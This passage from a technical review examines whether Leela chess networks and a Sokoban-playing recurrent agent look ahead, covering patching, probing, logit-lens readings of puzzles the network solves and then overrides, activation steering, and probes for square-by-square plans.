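The evidence for the 7th move is weak. Cruz collected about 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. In the type labelled 1123456, patching the 7th move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz interprets this as the limit of the network's look-ahead. However, long puzzles are scarce, so Cruz had to relax the filter, which could also have weakened the signal. The network had to give at least 50% probability to the 1st, 2nd and 3rd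 moves, but the filter set no such condition on the 5th or 7th. In some of these puzzles, the network might not find the last moves even when it reaches those positions, so there would be no 7th move for the probe to detect.

In 12345 puzzles, the opponent's 4th move was also harder to read from the network with probes than the player's 5th. This is odd because a program that played the line out one move at a time would need the 4th move before it could find the 5th. Cruz suggests that the network may store the opponent's moves in a form that suits the probe less well. The network may also reach the 5th move without first finding the 4th, much as a human player can spot a possible checkmate and then work out the moves that lead to it.

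### Different attention heads for different tactics

The attention head L12H12, which carries information from the 3rd move's square back to the 1st, matters mainly in 112 puzzles. Patching it there lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73, the largest effect of any head on 3-move puzzles. That would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. In 122 and 123 puzzles no single head had a strong effect, and in 111 puzzles, where all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more.

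L12H12 also has a role in longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th move's square to the squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. Cruz proposes that the head responds to a local arrangement of moves, mainly a sacrifice followed by a move elsewhere, wherever it occurs in the line. But in 12334 puzzles, the proposal predicts that the head should draw mainly on the 5th move, and it draws mainly on the 3rd. In 12344 puzzles, the head seems to do something unrelated.

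L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. L12H17 has little effect in 3-move puzzles, but in several types of 5-move puzzle it is the main head that moves information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square.

This division of labour fits either side of the debate about look-ahead. If L12H12 does the same job at different points in a line, it is a reusable part of the kind that a general method for working out consequences would need. But such a method would not obviously need one head for checkmates and another for other wins, while a collection of learned tactics could easily be organised that way. Cruz describes the reusable part as a general "pattern-matching" mechanism, but that term does little to settle the debate because a general method could also use such a part.

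### Puzzles with two candidate lines

Search requires comparing lines, so Cruz looked for puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, the network had to give both the expected reply and the follow-up at least 70%. The four squares where the player's pieces land had to be different, so that patching one would not affect another. Cruz also excluded checkmates, because the network seems to treat them differently. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

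One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's official solution. The network rates the other about as highly, but that line is usually worse.

The altered boards for this test had to make the first moves of both lines, A and B, much less attractive while keeping them legal. Patching the square of B's first move consistently made the network favour A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's third move also often raised the odds of A's first move, so how strongly the network favours B depends partly on information stored at the square where B's follow-up would land.

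Cruz writes that such interventions often lead the network to pick the other line, but does not give a rate. The published measurements are average changes in log-odds for four types of puzzle, with 36 to 111 puzzles of each type. These changes are smaller than in puzzles with one clear line. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities before the intervention, so a modest shift might not change which move the network favours.

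A shift from B to A does not require the network to compare them, either. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 100%, so lowering B's logit alone raises the probability of every other move. Suppose A and B each start at 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's logit by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, B falls to about 23% and A rises to about 63%. Two pattern detectors that do not interact would produce this result.

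Cruz found that the head L12H12 carried information from each line's 3rd move to the same line's 1st move, but hardly any from one line to the other. This doesn't rule out search, because a chess program can also evaluate lines separately and then choose the one with the highest score. The test does not examine how the network arrives at each score, so it can't distinguish this kind of search from two patterns recognized side by side.

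In a few positions the lines did seem to interact. Cruz looked for puzzles of the 112 type where two different 1st moves both force checkmate, found none among the 4 million, and composed some by hand. In these, L12H12 also linked the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other. In one position the network chose neither checkmate, although the head still attended weakly to the squares involved. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves the network had preferred, the network switched to the checkmates and the head attended to those squares much more strongly. These observations are suggestive, but they come from a handful of unusual positions, and attention between two squares does not show that the network weighs one line against the other.

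Jenner's informal trial comes closer to testing whether the network compares lines. The network's evaluation collapsed only after he blocked both ways of starting a checkmate, and he told Filan that the evaluation seemed to work like a logical "or", or a maximum. A search program also values a position by its best line, so losing one of two winning lines should not lower the value. But two separate detectors for winning patterns could produce the same result if either one were enough to signal a win.

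Lin and colleagues measured how separate the lines are in BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into features and, for each of the network's top two moves, collected the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of the distinct features in the two sets combined. The overlap was only 1.63%, or about 3 features, when the network strongly preferred one move, and 8.39% when it had no clear preference.

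Lin and colleagues then removed features one at a time and measured how much later features changed. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and later features for the other move by 1.8%. They call this parallel reasoning. Some separation follows from the network's design, because it scores each move from the squares where the move begins and ends. The overlap was higher (13.7%) when both moves began on the same square. The measurements are consistent with a network that develops its candidate moves separately and chooses between them by their final scores, but they do not show whether it develops them by looking ahead.

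### Patterns that span several moves

In the comments on Jenner's post about the project, a critic argued that all the evidence fits a network that has learned to recognise tactics lasting several moves. Early in training, such a network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. When this leads to a blunder, training would add exceptions. The knight sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough examples, the pattern would include almost everything that decides whether the sacrifice works.

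Such a network would need information about h4, because the sacrifice depends on whether the rook can safely land there. Patching h4 would therefore damage its choice of move, and a probe could recover the rook's destination. The critic argues that any network that reliably solves these positions must have this information somewhere, so finding it does not show how the network obtained it.

Pattern recognition can also explain most of what Cruz found. A 5-move tactic would be a larger pattern, and a weak signal at the 7th move would mean the training games contained too few examples of patterns that long. Two candidate lines would be two patterns that fit the same position. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

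The critic distinguishes pattern recognition from looking ahead by how a network plays in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no game in the training data featured a piece blocking a checkmate on the h-file. A network that only recognized patterns might still encode how bishops move, but that information would not be connected to the sacrifice, so the network would give up the knight without getting checkmate. A network that looked ahead would evaluate the bishop's move to h6 as a reply and find that the king escapes.

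Jenner replied that he could not find a sharp boundary between patterns and algorithms. A network that had seen a bishop block a rook's checkmate on h4 might learn only that case, or it might learn a rule that covers the whole h-file, any checkmate by a rook, checkmates by other pieces, or even attacks that trap a queen. Each step makes the mechanism more general, but no step obviously turns it from a pattern into an algorithm. He imagined a range from a table of memorised positions to a brute-force search with no chess knowledge, and placed Leela far from both ends.

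The critic considers every mechanism on Jenner's list to be pattern recognition, however broad. Looking ahead, by contrast, means going through the moves and seeing where they lead, and it can give near certainty about a combination nobody has played before.

The critic is right that none of the interventions measures how general the mechanism is. But the objection becomes less definite as the patterns it proposes get broader. A pattern that could detect whether any piece, on any square, can interrupt any checkmate would do much of what looking ahead does. The evidence that the network reuses the same heads at different points in a line, and depends on heads that follow the movements of particular pieces, counts against the simplest version of the objection, in which the network has memorised specific positions. It counts much less against a version in which the network builds its patterns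 from general parts.

A case from Lin and colleagues shows that even a very strong network can be far from calculating reliably. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. If the other moves also win, training may do little to make the network prefer the quickest. However, removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raises the queen move to 91.7%. The network does respond to facts that decide whether the checkmate works. When the researchers copied in a feature that made h7 look defended by a black rook, the queen move fell to 9.3%. But its choice apparently also depends on facts that a search program would ignore once it had found the checkmate.

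### Testing the network on composed problems

The critic later tested the objection on chess compositions, positions invented as puzzles. Composers usually want solutions that are hard to guess, and their positions look different from those in ordinary games. A network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle with compositions more than one that calculates.

The critic gathered 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German chess composition association, and had 54,424 left after removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish. In many of these, White has an overwhelming advantage and the challenge is to find the fastest win, which Leela is not trained to do. The critic therefore kept the 1,895 problems in which only one move wins. In 1,274 of these, White can force checkmate in fewer than ten of its own moves.

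Without search, Leela's network chose the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 positions. That is a strong result for a single forward pass, and far better than choosing legal moves at random. The critic then used two kinds of evidence to examine whether the network's choices depended on what made the moves right.

One was the depth of the checkmate. Longer checkmates are harder for a player or program that calculates, because there are more moves to work through and more chances to miss something. The network solved the longer ones more often, but the critic's own explanation weakens this result as evidence against look-ahead. The composer of a short problem has only a few moves in which to be surprising, so the first move is probably stranger. If so, first moves are harder to guess in short problems, and the solution rate cannot isolate the effect of depth.

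The network's estimates of its winning chances are stronger evidence. A player who finds a forced checkmate becomes certain of winning. But the network's average estimate was only about 40% in the checkmate problems it solved, whatever the length of the solution, and about 30% in those it missed. Even this gap may reflect differences between the two groups of problems. The estimates also depended heavily on material, the total value of each side's pieces. Among correctly solved problems, the average estimate fell to roughly zero when White was far enough behind in material, although White had a forced win in all of them.

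In most of the solved problems, the network seems to have picked the right first move without evaluating it as winning. An average of 40% could still include a minority in which it did evaluate the move as winning, for example if it gave 100% in a quarter of the problems and 20% in the rest. But the critic also compared the full distributions for solved and missed problems and found no big difference, so a large minority is unlikely. The critic drew a stronger conclusion, that deliberate calculation accounts for no substantial part of the network's skill at puzzles.

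### Jenner's reply and what both sides concede

Jenner agreed with much of the description but disagreed about what it meant for his results. He suggested that the composed problems are so hard that the network often fails to work out the solution and finds the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural for unrelated reasons. He had removed most such cases from his own dataset by filtering it with a weaker network, Little Demon 2, but the composed problems had not been filtered this way. When Leela finds a move that the weaker network rates as bad, it is more likely to have detected the tactic that justifies the move.

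Based on this explanation, he predicted that Little Demon 2 would give a fair amount of probability to many of the correct first moves in the composed problems. He expected Leela to be less confident in those moves than in the correct first moves in his own puzzles, and often to get a later move wrong even after a correct first move. He also expected his patching experiments to show smaller effects on the composed problems. He offered to test these predictions if the critic shared the dataset.

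The critic had considered filtering out problems that a weaker network could solve, but expected the opposite complaint. The remaining problems would be hard for this kind of network, so a poor result from Leela would prove little. The worry is reasonable, and it shows why comparing results from the two datasets can't settle the matter. The filter used by Jenner and colleagues makes look-ahead easier to find if it exists, while the composed problems include many that Leela fails and an unknown number that it gets right for the wrong reasons.

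By the end of the exchange, the two agreed more than their starting positions suggest. The critic accepted that the results also fit a mixture of mostly pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. They still disagreed about the mechanism in the positions where Leela does find the tactic.

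### Results that would separate the two views

The critic proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate. The experimenter would remove one kind of tactic from the examples used for checkmate prediction, but leave it in the examples used for choosing moves. The network would then learn to play the tactic without being trained to predict that it leads to checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it can still predict the checkmate by following its own moves to the end.

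The critic expected such a network to recognise few or none of the missing checkmates. Jenner expected it to succeed if the missing tactic was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad category such as every checkmate on the back rank. Because their predictions differed, at least for narrow tactics, this test is the most useful proposal in the exchange. A success would still need careful interpretation, though. Jenner pointed out that success becomes more likely the more computation the two tasks share, and shared features might be enough for the network to recognise the missing checkmates without any look-ahead.

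Help-mates are a less decisive test. In these problems both sides cooperate to get one king checkmated, so the pieces move as usual, but the replies a network has learned to expect are wrong. The critic suggested that a network with a general look-ahead algorithm should adapt to help-mates far more easily than one that relies on stored competitive tactics. Jenner also expected Leela to learn them faster than an untrained network would, but mainly because its existing patterns would help, so quick learning would not change his mind or, presumably, the critic's.

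Cruz suggests modified rules. The closest existing experiment used a different network. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. They removed from its training data every position that can arise only after a pawn's promotion, such as those with three white queens or with one player's two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles containing such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Its tactics therefore don't depend on having seen the exact set of pieces before. But the tactics may have been familiar, so a network that relies on fairly broad patterns could do equally well.

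Larger changes hurt the network's play more. In tournaments that Mészáros and colleagues ran against the five weakest settings of Stockfish, it came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the starting back-rank pieces but keeps the goal. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports a similar fall for a smaller network without search, from a rating of 2054 against bots at standard chess to 1539 at Chess960. Against the mix of people and bots on Lichess, however, the 270-million-parameter network was rated about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position.

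The network did worst at Horde, although about 96% of its moves there were legal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The result doesn't clearly favour the pattern-recognition view, because even a program that searched perfectly for checkmate would have no win to search for as Black. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde for the same reason, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version built for chess variants. Changing the goal tests whether a network can work out the new goal, which is separate from whether it looks ahead.

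A better test would keep checkmate as the goal and change something that tactics depend on. For example, an experimenter could shorten the rook's reach to three squares and retrain Leela briefly on simple positions that teach the new rule but contain no sacrifices. If the network calculates, it should stop giving up a knight for a rook move that is no longer possible and start finding sacrifices that only work under the new rule. If it relies on stored tactics, it would have to relearn them one by one. Patching the square of the third move in the new sacrifices would then show whether the mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found operates in positions where the network cannot have memorised a pattern.

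## Chess solutions that are found and then overridden

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela solves. When the network gets a puzzle wrong, it may have failed to look ahead, or it may have worked out the right move and then chosen another. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reported that Leela's earlier layers sometimes favour a correct move that its final layers discard. The revised version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, investigates whether those moves came from look-ahead and why the network drops them.

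### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's policy head normally scores moves from the activations after the last of 15 layers. The logit lens applies the policy head to the activations from an earlier layer instead, to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Researchers first used the technique on language models, to see which next word the model would predict from each layer's activations.

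Leela's design requires an adjustment. In many language models, each layer adds its output to the residual stream and otherwise leaves the total alone. Leela rescales the total after every addition:

h′_l = LayerNorm(α·h_(l−1) + a_l)

h_l = LayerNorm(α·h′_l + m_l)

Here h_l is a square's list of activations after layer l, a_l and m_l are the contributions of attention and the MLP, and α is a constant of about 2.34. LayerNorm standardises the list, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The policy head was trained on activations that had been through all of these steps, and activations from layer 6 have not.

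Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the forward pass to the end but set a_l and m_l to zero in every layer after the one they want to read. They keep the learned scales and drop the biases. Keeping the biases would change the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

In a tournament between the moves read from each layer, numbered 0 to 14, layer 0 earned a rating of 609, layer 11 reached 1117, layer 12 reached 1356, layer 13 reached 1670, and the full network reached 2268. More than two thirds of the improvement after layer 0 therefore comes in the last three layers. Layer 12 contains L12H12, the head that carries information from the 3rd move's square back to the 1st move's square.

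The logit lens does not work on every network. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B. It can mislead partly because different layers may represent the same feature differently. Their alternative, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer so that the layer's predictions match the final output. This training would penalise the disagreements between earlier layers and the final output that Sandmann and colleagues want to study.

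The steady rise in ratings suggests that the logit lens recovers meaningful preferences from Leela. But each reading comes from a network cut short at an intermediate layer, where the full network doesn't choose a move.

### A checkmate that the network drops

In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move is the network's top choice after some earlier layer but not in its final output. In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and checkmate on the next turn. Every other legal move leaves Black losing badly.

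| Layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before layer 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 45.7% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 47.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 59.3% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The correct move ranks first from layer 0 to layer 13, but the early readings are not good evidence that the network has found the checkmate. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, which looks like a crude preference for capturing with the queen. The rise at layer 12 is more interesting, because the network now strongly prefers the one capture that wins. At layer 14, the highest-ranked moves are quiet ones, led by the queen's retreat to c8.

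To collect more cases, Sandmann and colleagues filtered Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues had, using the same weaker network, but looked for puzzles where Leela drops the correct first move. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, which suggests that it can finish the line once the first move has been played. They found 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

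A puzzle counts as involving a sacrifice if the player's material falls below its starting value at some point in the solution. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The network replaces that first move with a quiet move in 68.3%.

### Look-ahead in puzzles the network gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the squares where the 1st and 3rd moves land again had unusually large effects. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the 3rd move's square did more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9% met this standard.

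The sizes of these effects are hard to compare with those in solved puzzles. For solved puzzles, the researchers required the altered board to push the correct move's probability below 10%. In forgotten puzzles that probability is often below 10% already, so they only required the move's log-odds to fall by at least 1. Patching then has less to remove, so its effects should be smaller.

The connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's also contributes to the correct move's log-odds in forgotten puzzles. Setting this single weight to zero lowered those log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, this had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

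These results concern a move that the network was not going to play anyway. To test whether look-ahead had originally led the network to rank that move first, the researchers zeroed the same weight and read the network's choice after layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles where the patching test had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at that layer.

| Weights set to zero | Correct move loses first place | Its log-odds fall by more than 1 |
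|---|---|---|
| L12H12, from the 3rd move's square to the 1st | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| The same connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The largest other weight in each of those heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

L13H3, another head that Cruz linked to look-ahead, seems to compensate partly for the loss of L12H12. The correct move often leads only narrowly at this stage, with a median probability of 39%, which explains why even the control ablations sometimes displace it from first place. Ablating the look-ahead connections still displaces it much more often, which is good evidence that look-ahead produced the discarded choice in a sizeable share of these puzzles.

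But in more than half of them, the correct move stays ranked first without either connection. Sandmann and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, since the information can travel by other routes. That is plausible, but in some puzzles the move may also rank first for simpler reasons, as it seems to after layer 0 in the checkmate example. Such cases are probably more common in the full set, because the correct move still ranks first after layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

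Probes recovered the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. The researchers had to give the probes the correct first move, because the network's own choice was wrong. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

None of this rules out pattern recognition, since a network could override a long tactic it had recognised just as easily as one it had calculated.

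### Why the network's evaluation stays low

On average, the value head gives a low chance of winning before the correct move is played, although it might be expected to give a high one if the network has found a forced win. In the checkmate example, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen capture and 99.8% after it. Across all forgotten puzzles, the average is 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. The critic of Jenner and colleagues had used similarly low estimates on composed problems as evidence against calculation.

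Sandmann and colleagues offer another explanation. The value head learns to predict the results of games, so its estimate should reflect the moves the network is likely to play, including its mistakes. If π(m) is the probability of move m, and V is the value of a position for the player choosing the move, then

V(now) ≈ Σ_m π(m) · V(after m)

On forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move contributes 12.8 of those 23.0 points, because the network assigns it a probability of 16.9% on average and estimates a winning chance of about 76% after it is played. Low estimates are therefore expected from a network that usually plays the wrong move.

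This weakens the critic's argument, because a low estimate no longer shows that the network missed the tactic. The evidence supports the claim that the network represents the later moves and that this information favours the correct first move until something else outweighs it. It doesn't show that the network ever computed that this move wins.

### A late preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that the last layers apply a general preference for safe play. To measure it, they borrowed handwritten formulas from Stockfish 8, an engine released in 2016, which score features of a position such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a score:

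Δc_l = Σ_m π_l(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)]

Here c is the score for one concept and π_l(m) is the probability of move m read from layer l. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 10, the result is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This matches what happens in forgotten puzzles, where the network finds the solution and then overrides it, but the shift towards defence and the loss of solutions could occur together without one causing the other.

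The researchers tested the cause by steering the network's activations. For each concept and layer, they found the direction that most increases the final output's preference for that concept, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added or subtracted this direction on all 64 squares. The best setting was to subtract, after layer 13, the direction for reducing the opponent's threats, which made the network give less weight to those threats.

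Steering raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the steering strength. With the strength fixed at its best value, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not in the general set. Fifty random directions, tuned in the same way, did much worse on average.

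The recovery rate is high for such a simple change, and the separate test set rules out that the researchers merely tuned the steering to the forgotten puzzles. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer. Together with the other reported figures, this implies that roughly 240 of the 519 gains were new solutions rather than recovered ones. A general push towards attacking moves would produce both kinds of gain, because attacking moves succeed far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions.

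Steering might simply make the network prefer captures and checks, which would have nothing to do with safety. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each Stockfish concept identifies captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that identified them better also tended to work better for steering, but the correlation was only moderate. Three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this correlation predicted. The exception was the network's own king safety, which seems closest to caution but helped only in the last layers.

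An experiment that steered the network at a much earlier layer gives more direct evidence of the override. Pushing the network after layer 2 towards attacks on the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1% and recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the push barely changed the correct move's probability in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in the move's log-odds appeared in the final layer. The early push therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the final layer's override, with little effect on how the network finds the move.

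The label "safety" is an interpretation. Stockfish's formulas describe a position after one move, and Leela may use features that don't correspond to any of them. Steering also changed the activations by half their average size, a large intervention that may have several effects. Measuring how the steered network plays ordinary games would show how much its play suffers from taking more risks.

### The training target favours the correct move

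Leela learns to imitate the results of a search. Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the network drops the correct move because the search ranks a safer move higher. They ran the search from Leela's training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the network for playing the solution. In 77.5% of them, the probabilities read from layer 13 were closer to the training target than the final output was.

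The last layer is still useful overall. In solved puzzles, it raises the median probability of the correct move from 47% to 80%, and without it the network would choose the wrong first move in 23.3% of these puzzles. A preference for safety could therefore work well in the positions Leela trained on but fail in unusual ones where a sacrifice wins.

Leela usually avoids the mistake when it plays with its normal search. A search limited to eight positions finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and one limited to 2,048 finds it in 99.1%. The search can find the move because the value head rates most of the positions as winning once the first move has been played.

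### Consequences for ablation tests

A wrong answer is weak evidence that a network did not look ahead. Leela missed almost half of the composed problems described in the previous section, but it may have found the solutions to some of them and then overridden them. Reading the network's choice after each layer, and patching activations on the squares of later moves, would help distinguish these cases from problems where Leela never found the tactic.

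Finding look-ahead is also not enough to predict what the network will do. In the checkmate example, zeroing the single L12H12 weight lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a log-odds reduction of 1.79. This effect is large by the standards of the original experiments, yet the network gets the puzzle wrong with or without the connection. An ablation test can show that a mechanism makes a move more likely, but the network's choice also depends on how much the rest of the network makes that move less likely.

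The same problem can arise outside chess. Sandmann and colleagues cite *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2024), which studied language models given false examples. Correct answers could be read from the models' middle layers, but later layers overrode them.

### Finding the override itself

The detailed causal tests all come from one Leela network. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in Leela networks of other sizes and training generations, so the phenomenon isn't limited to one set of weights. But they did not test whether a preference for safety causes it in those networks. They also could not check whether Leela's unusual rescaling of the residual stream contributes to the forgetting, because Leela's developers have not released a version that leaves the stream unscaled, as many language models do.

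They also don't know which components carry out the override. The final layer's MLP is a likely candidate, because its output is far larger than those of earlier MLPs. Lin and colleagues' method, which breaks both attention and MLPs into features, might identify the features in the last layers that make the network less likely to play a winning sacrifice. Removing only those features would be a more precise test than steering all 64 squares. If a preference for safety causes the override, the network should then recover its forgotten solutions without becoming more aggressive in positions where the quiet move is right.

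## Redirecting the plans of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and, unlike the chess network, did not learn by imitating the results of a search program. The main chess experiments measured how far the right move's log-odds fell when information about later moves was missing. Bush and colleagues also tried to replace their network's plan with a different one, to see whether it would carry out the new plan.

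### Pushes that can't be undone

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and floor and must push every box onto a marked target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player can't push two boxes at once or pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level can't be solved unless that corner is a target.

A push that makes a Sokoban level unsolvable may look like progress. Suppose one target lies in the entrance to a corridor, with a box beside it, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the entrance target earns a reward but blocks the only way in. The player should push this box aside, put the second box on the far target, and fill the entrance last. A player that always takes the nearest reward fails this level, and the mistake only becomes apparent many steps later.

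In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) generated 900,000 training levels, too many for a network to rely on memorised solutions. Each level has four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 playing area. The researchers built the medium and hard sets from levels that previously trained networks had failed ten times.

### A network without a model of the game

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. In Sokoban, it gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Some agents also have a model of the game, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a search algorithm that tries out actions in the model. The agent that Guez and colleagues designed is model-free, so it has neither. Training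 makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards than expected. If the agent plans, it must have learned to do so because planning led to higher rewards.

The design is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The main version has three layers, and each layer keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the grid. To update a square, a layer combines its memory there with information from the neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. Before each action, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. DRC carries its memory from one step to the next, so it can continue an unfinished computation, whereas Leela starts afresh on every position. Bush and colleagues trained their copy for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels from the easiest set.

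### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues defined planning by an agent's behaviour, whatever its mechanism. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better when given more time. DRC did well on all three. It solved 99% of new levels in the easiest set, against 84% for an agent whose design included a model of the game, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

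To test whether the agent benefits from extra time to compute, they forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board does not change during these "thinking steps", but the network keeps computing. The agent's success on medium levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, showed no such gain.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. On levels that the agent solved only with these steps, going without them led it to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, the kind of mistake that blocks a corridor.

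The agent also sometimes walked in a loop, returning to the same square without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty. These loops seem to be mostly a way of gaining time for computation, though some may be accidental. Most of them began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to think for six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early loops. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. When they retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it used that option in place of many loops.

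These results make planning plausible, but they do not show what the network does during the thinking steps. Its memory starts out blank, and information about distant walls and boxes may need several ticks to spread. The network might need the extra steps only for this, and then recognise a familiar layout and make the first push it has learned for such layouts. The number of thinking steps a level required had little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. DRC therefore probably does not work like A*, but it could still plan in another way.

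### Reading a plan from the squares

Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning are that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. To look for plans, they guessed that the network would store them square by square, as its memory is laid out like the board. They probed for two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it will not enter it again.
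- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it will not push one off it again.

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the level had ended. If the agent pushes a box two squares to the right and then up, the first two squares on the box's route get the label "right" and the third gets "up".

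The only input to the probe for a square is the 32 numbers in one layer's memory of that square. The probe scores each of the five possible labels by taking the dot product of these numbers with a learned vector for that label, then outputs the label with the highest score. The baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the raw contents of the square.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because most squares have the label "never". The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label, F1 combines precision P (how many of the probe's predictions of that label are right) with recall R (how many of the true cases it finds):

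F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, so the rare directions count as much as "never". For box pushes, the baseline scored 0.96 on "never" but 0 on three of the four directions, which gives an average of about 0.25. The probe on the network's third layer averaged about 0.87.

Part of that gap arises because the baseline used data from only one square, while the network's memory for one square can already reflect the rest of the board. When both probes also received data from the neighbouring squares, the baseline rose to about 0.52 and the third-layer probe to about 0.94, which is still a large gap. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on harder levels and could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

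Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of its next ten actions. The probes for these actions took a whole layer's memory as input and had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but they predicted the actions only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The network seems to store where things will happen, but not a list of when, at least in a form these probes can read.

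### Plans that form over several ticks

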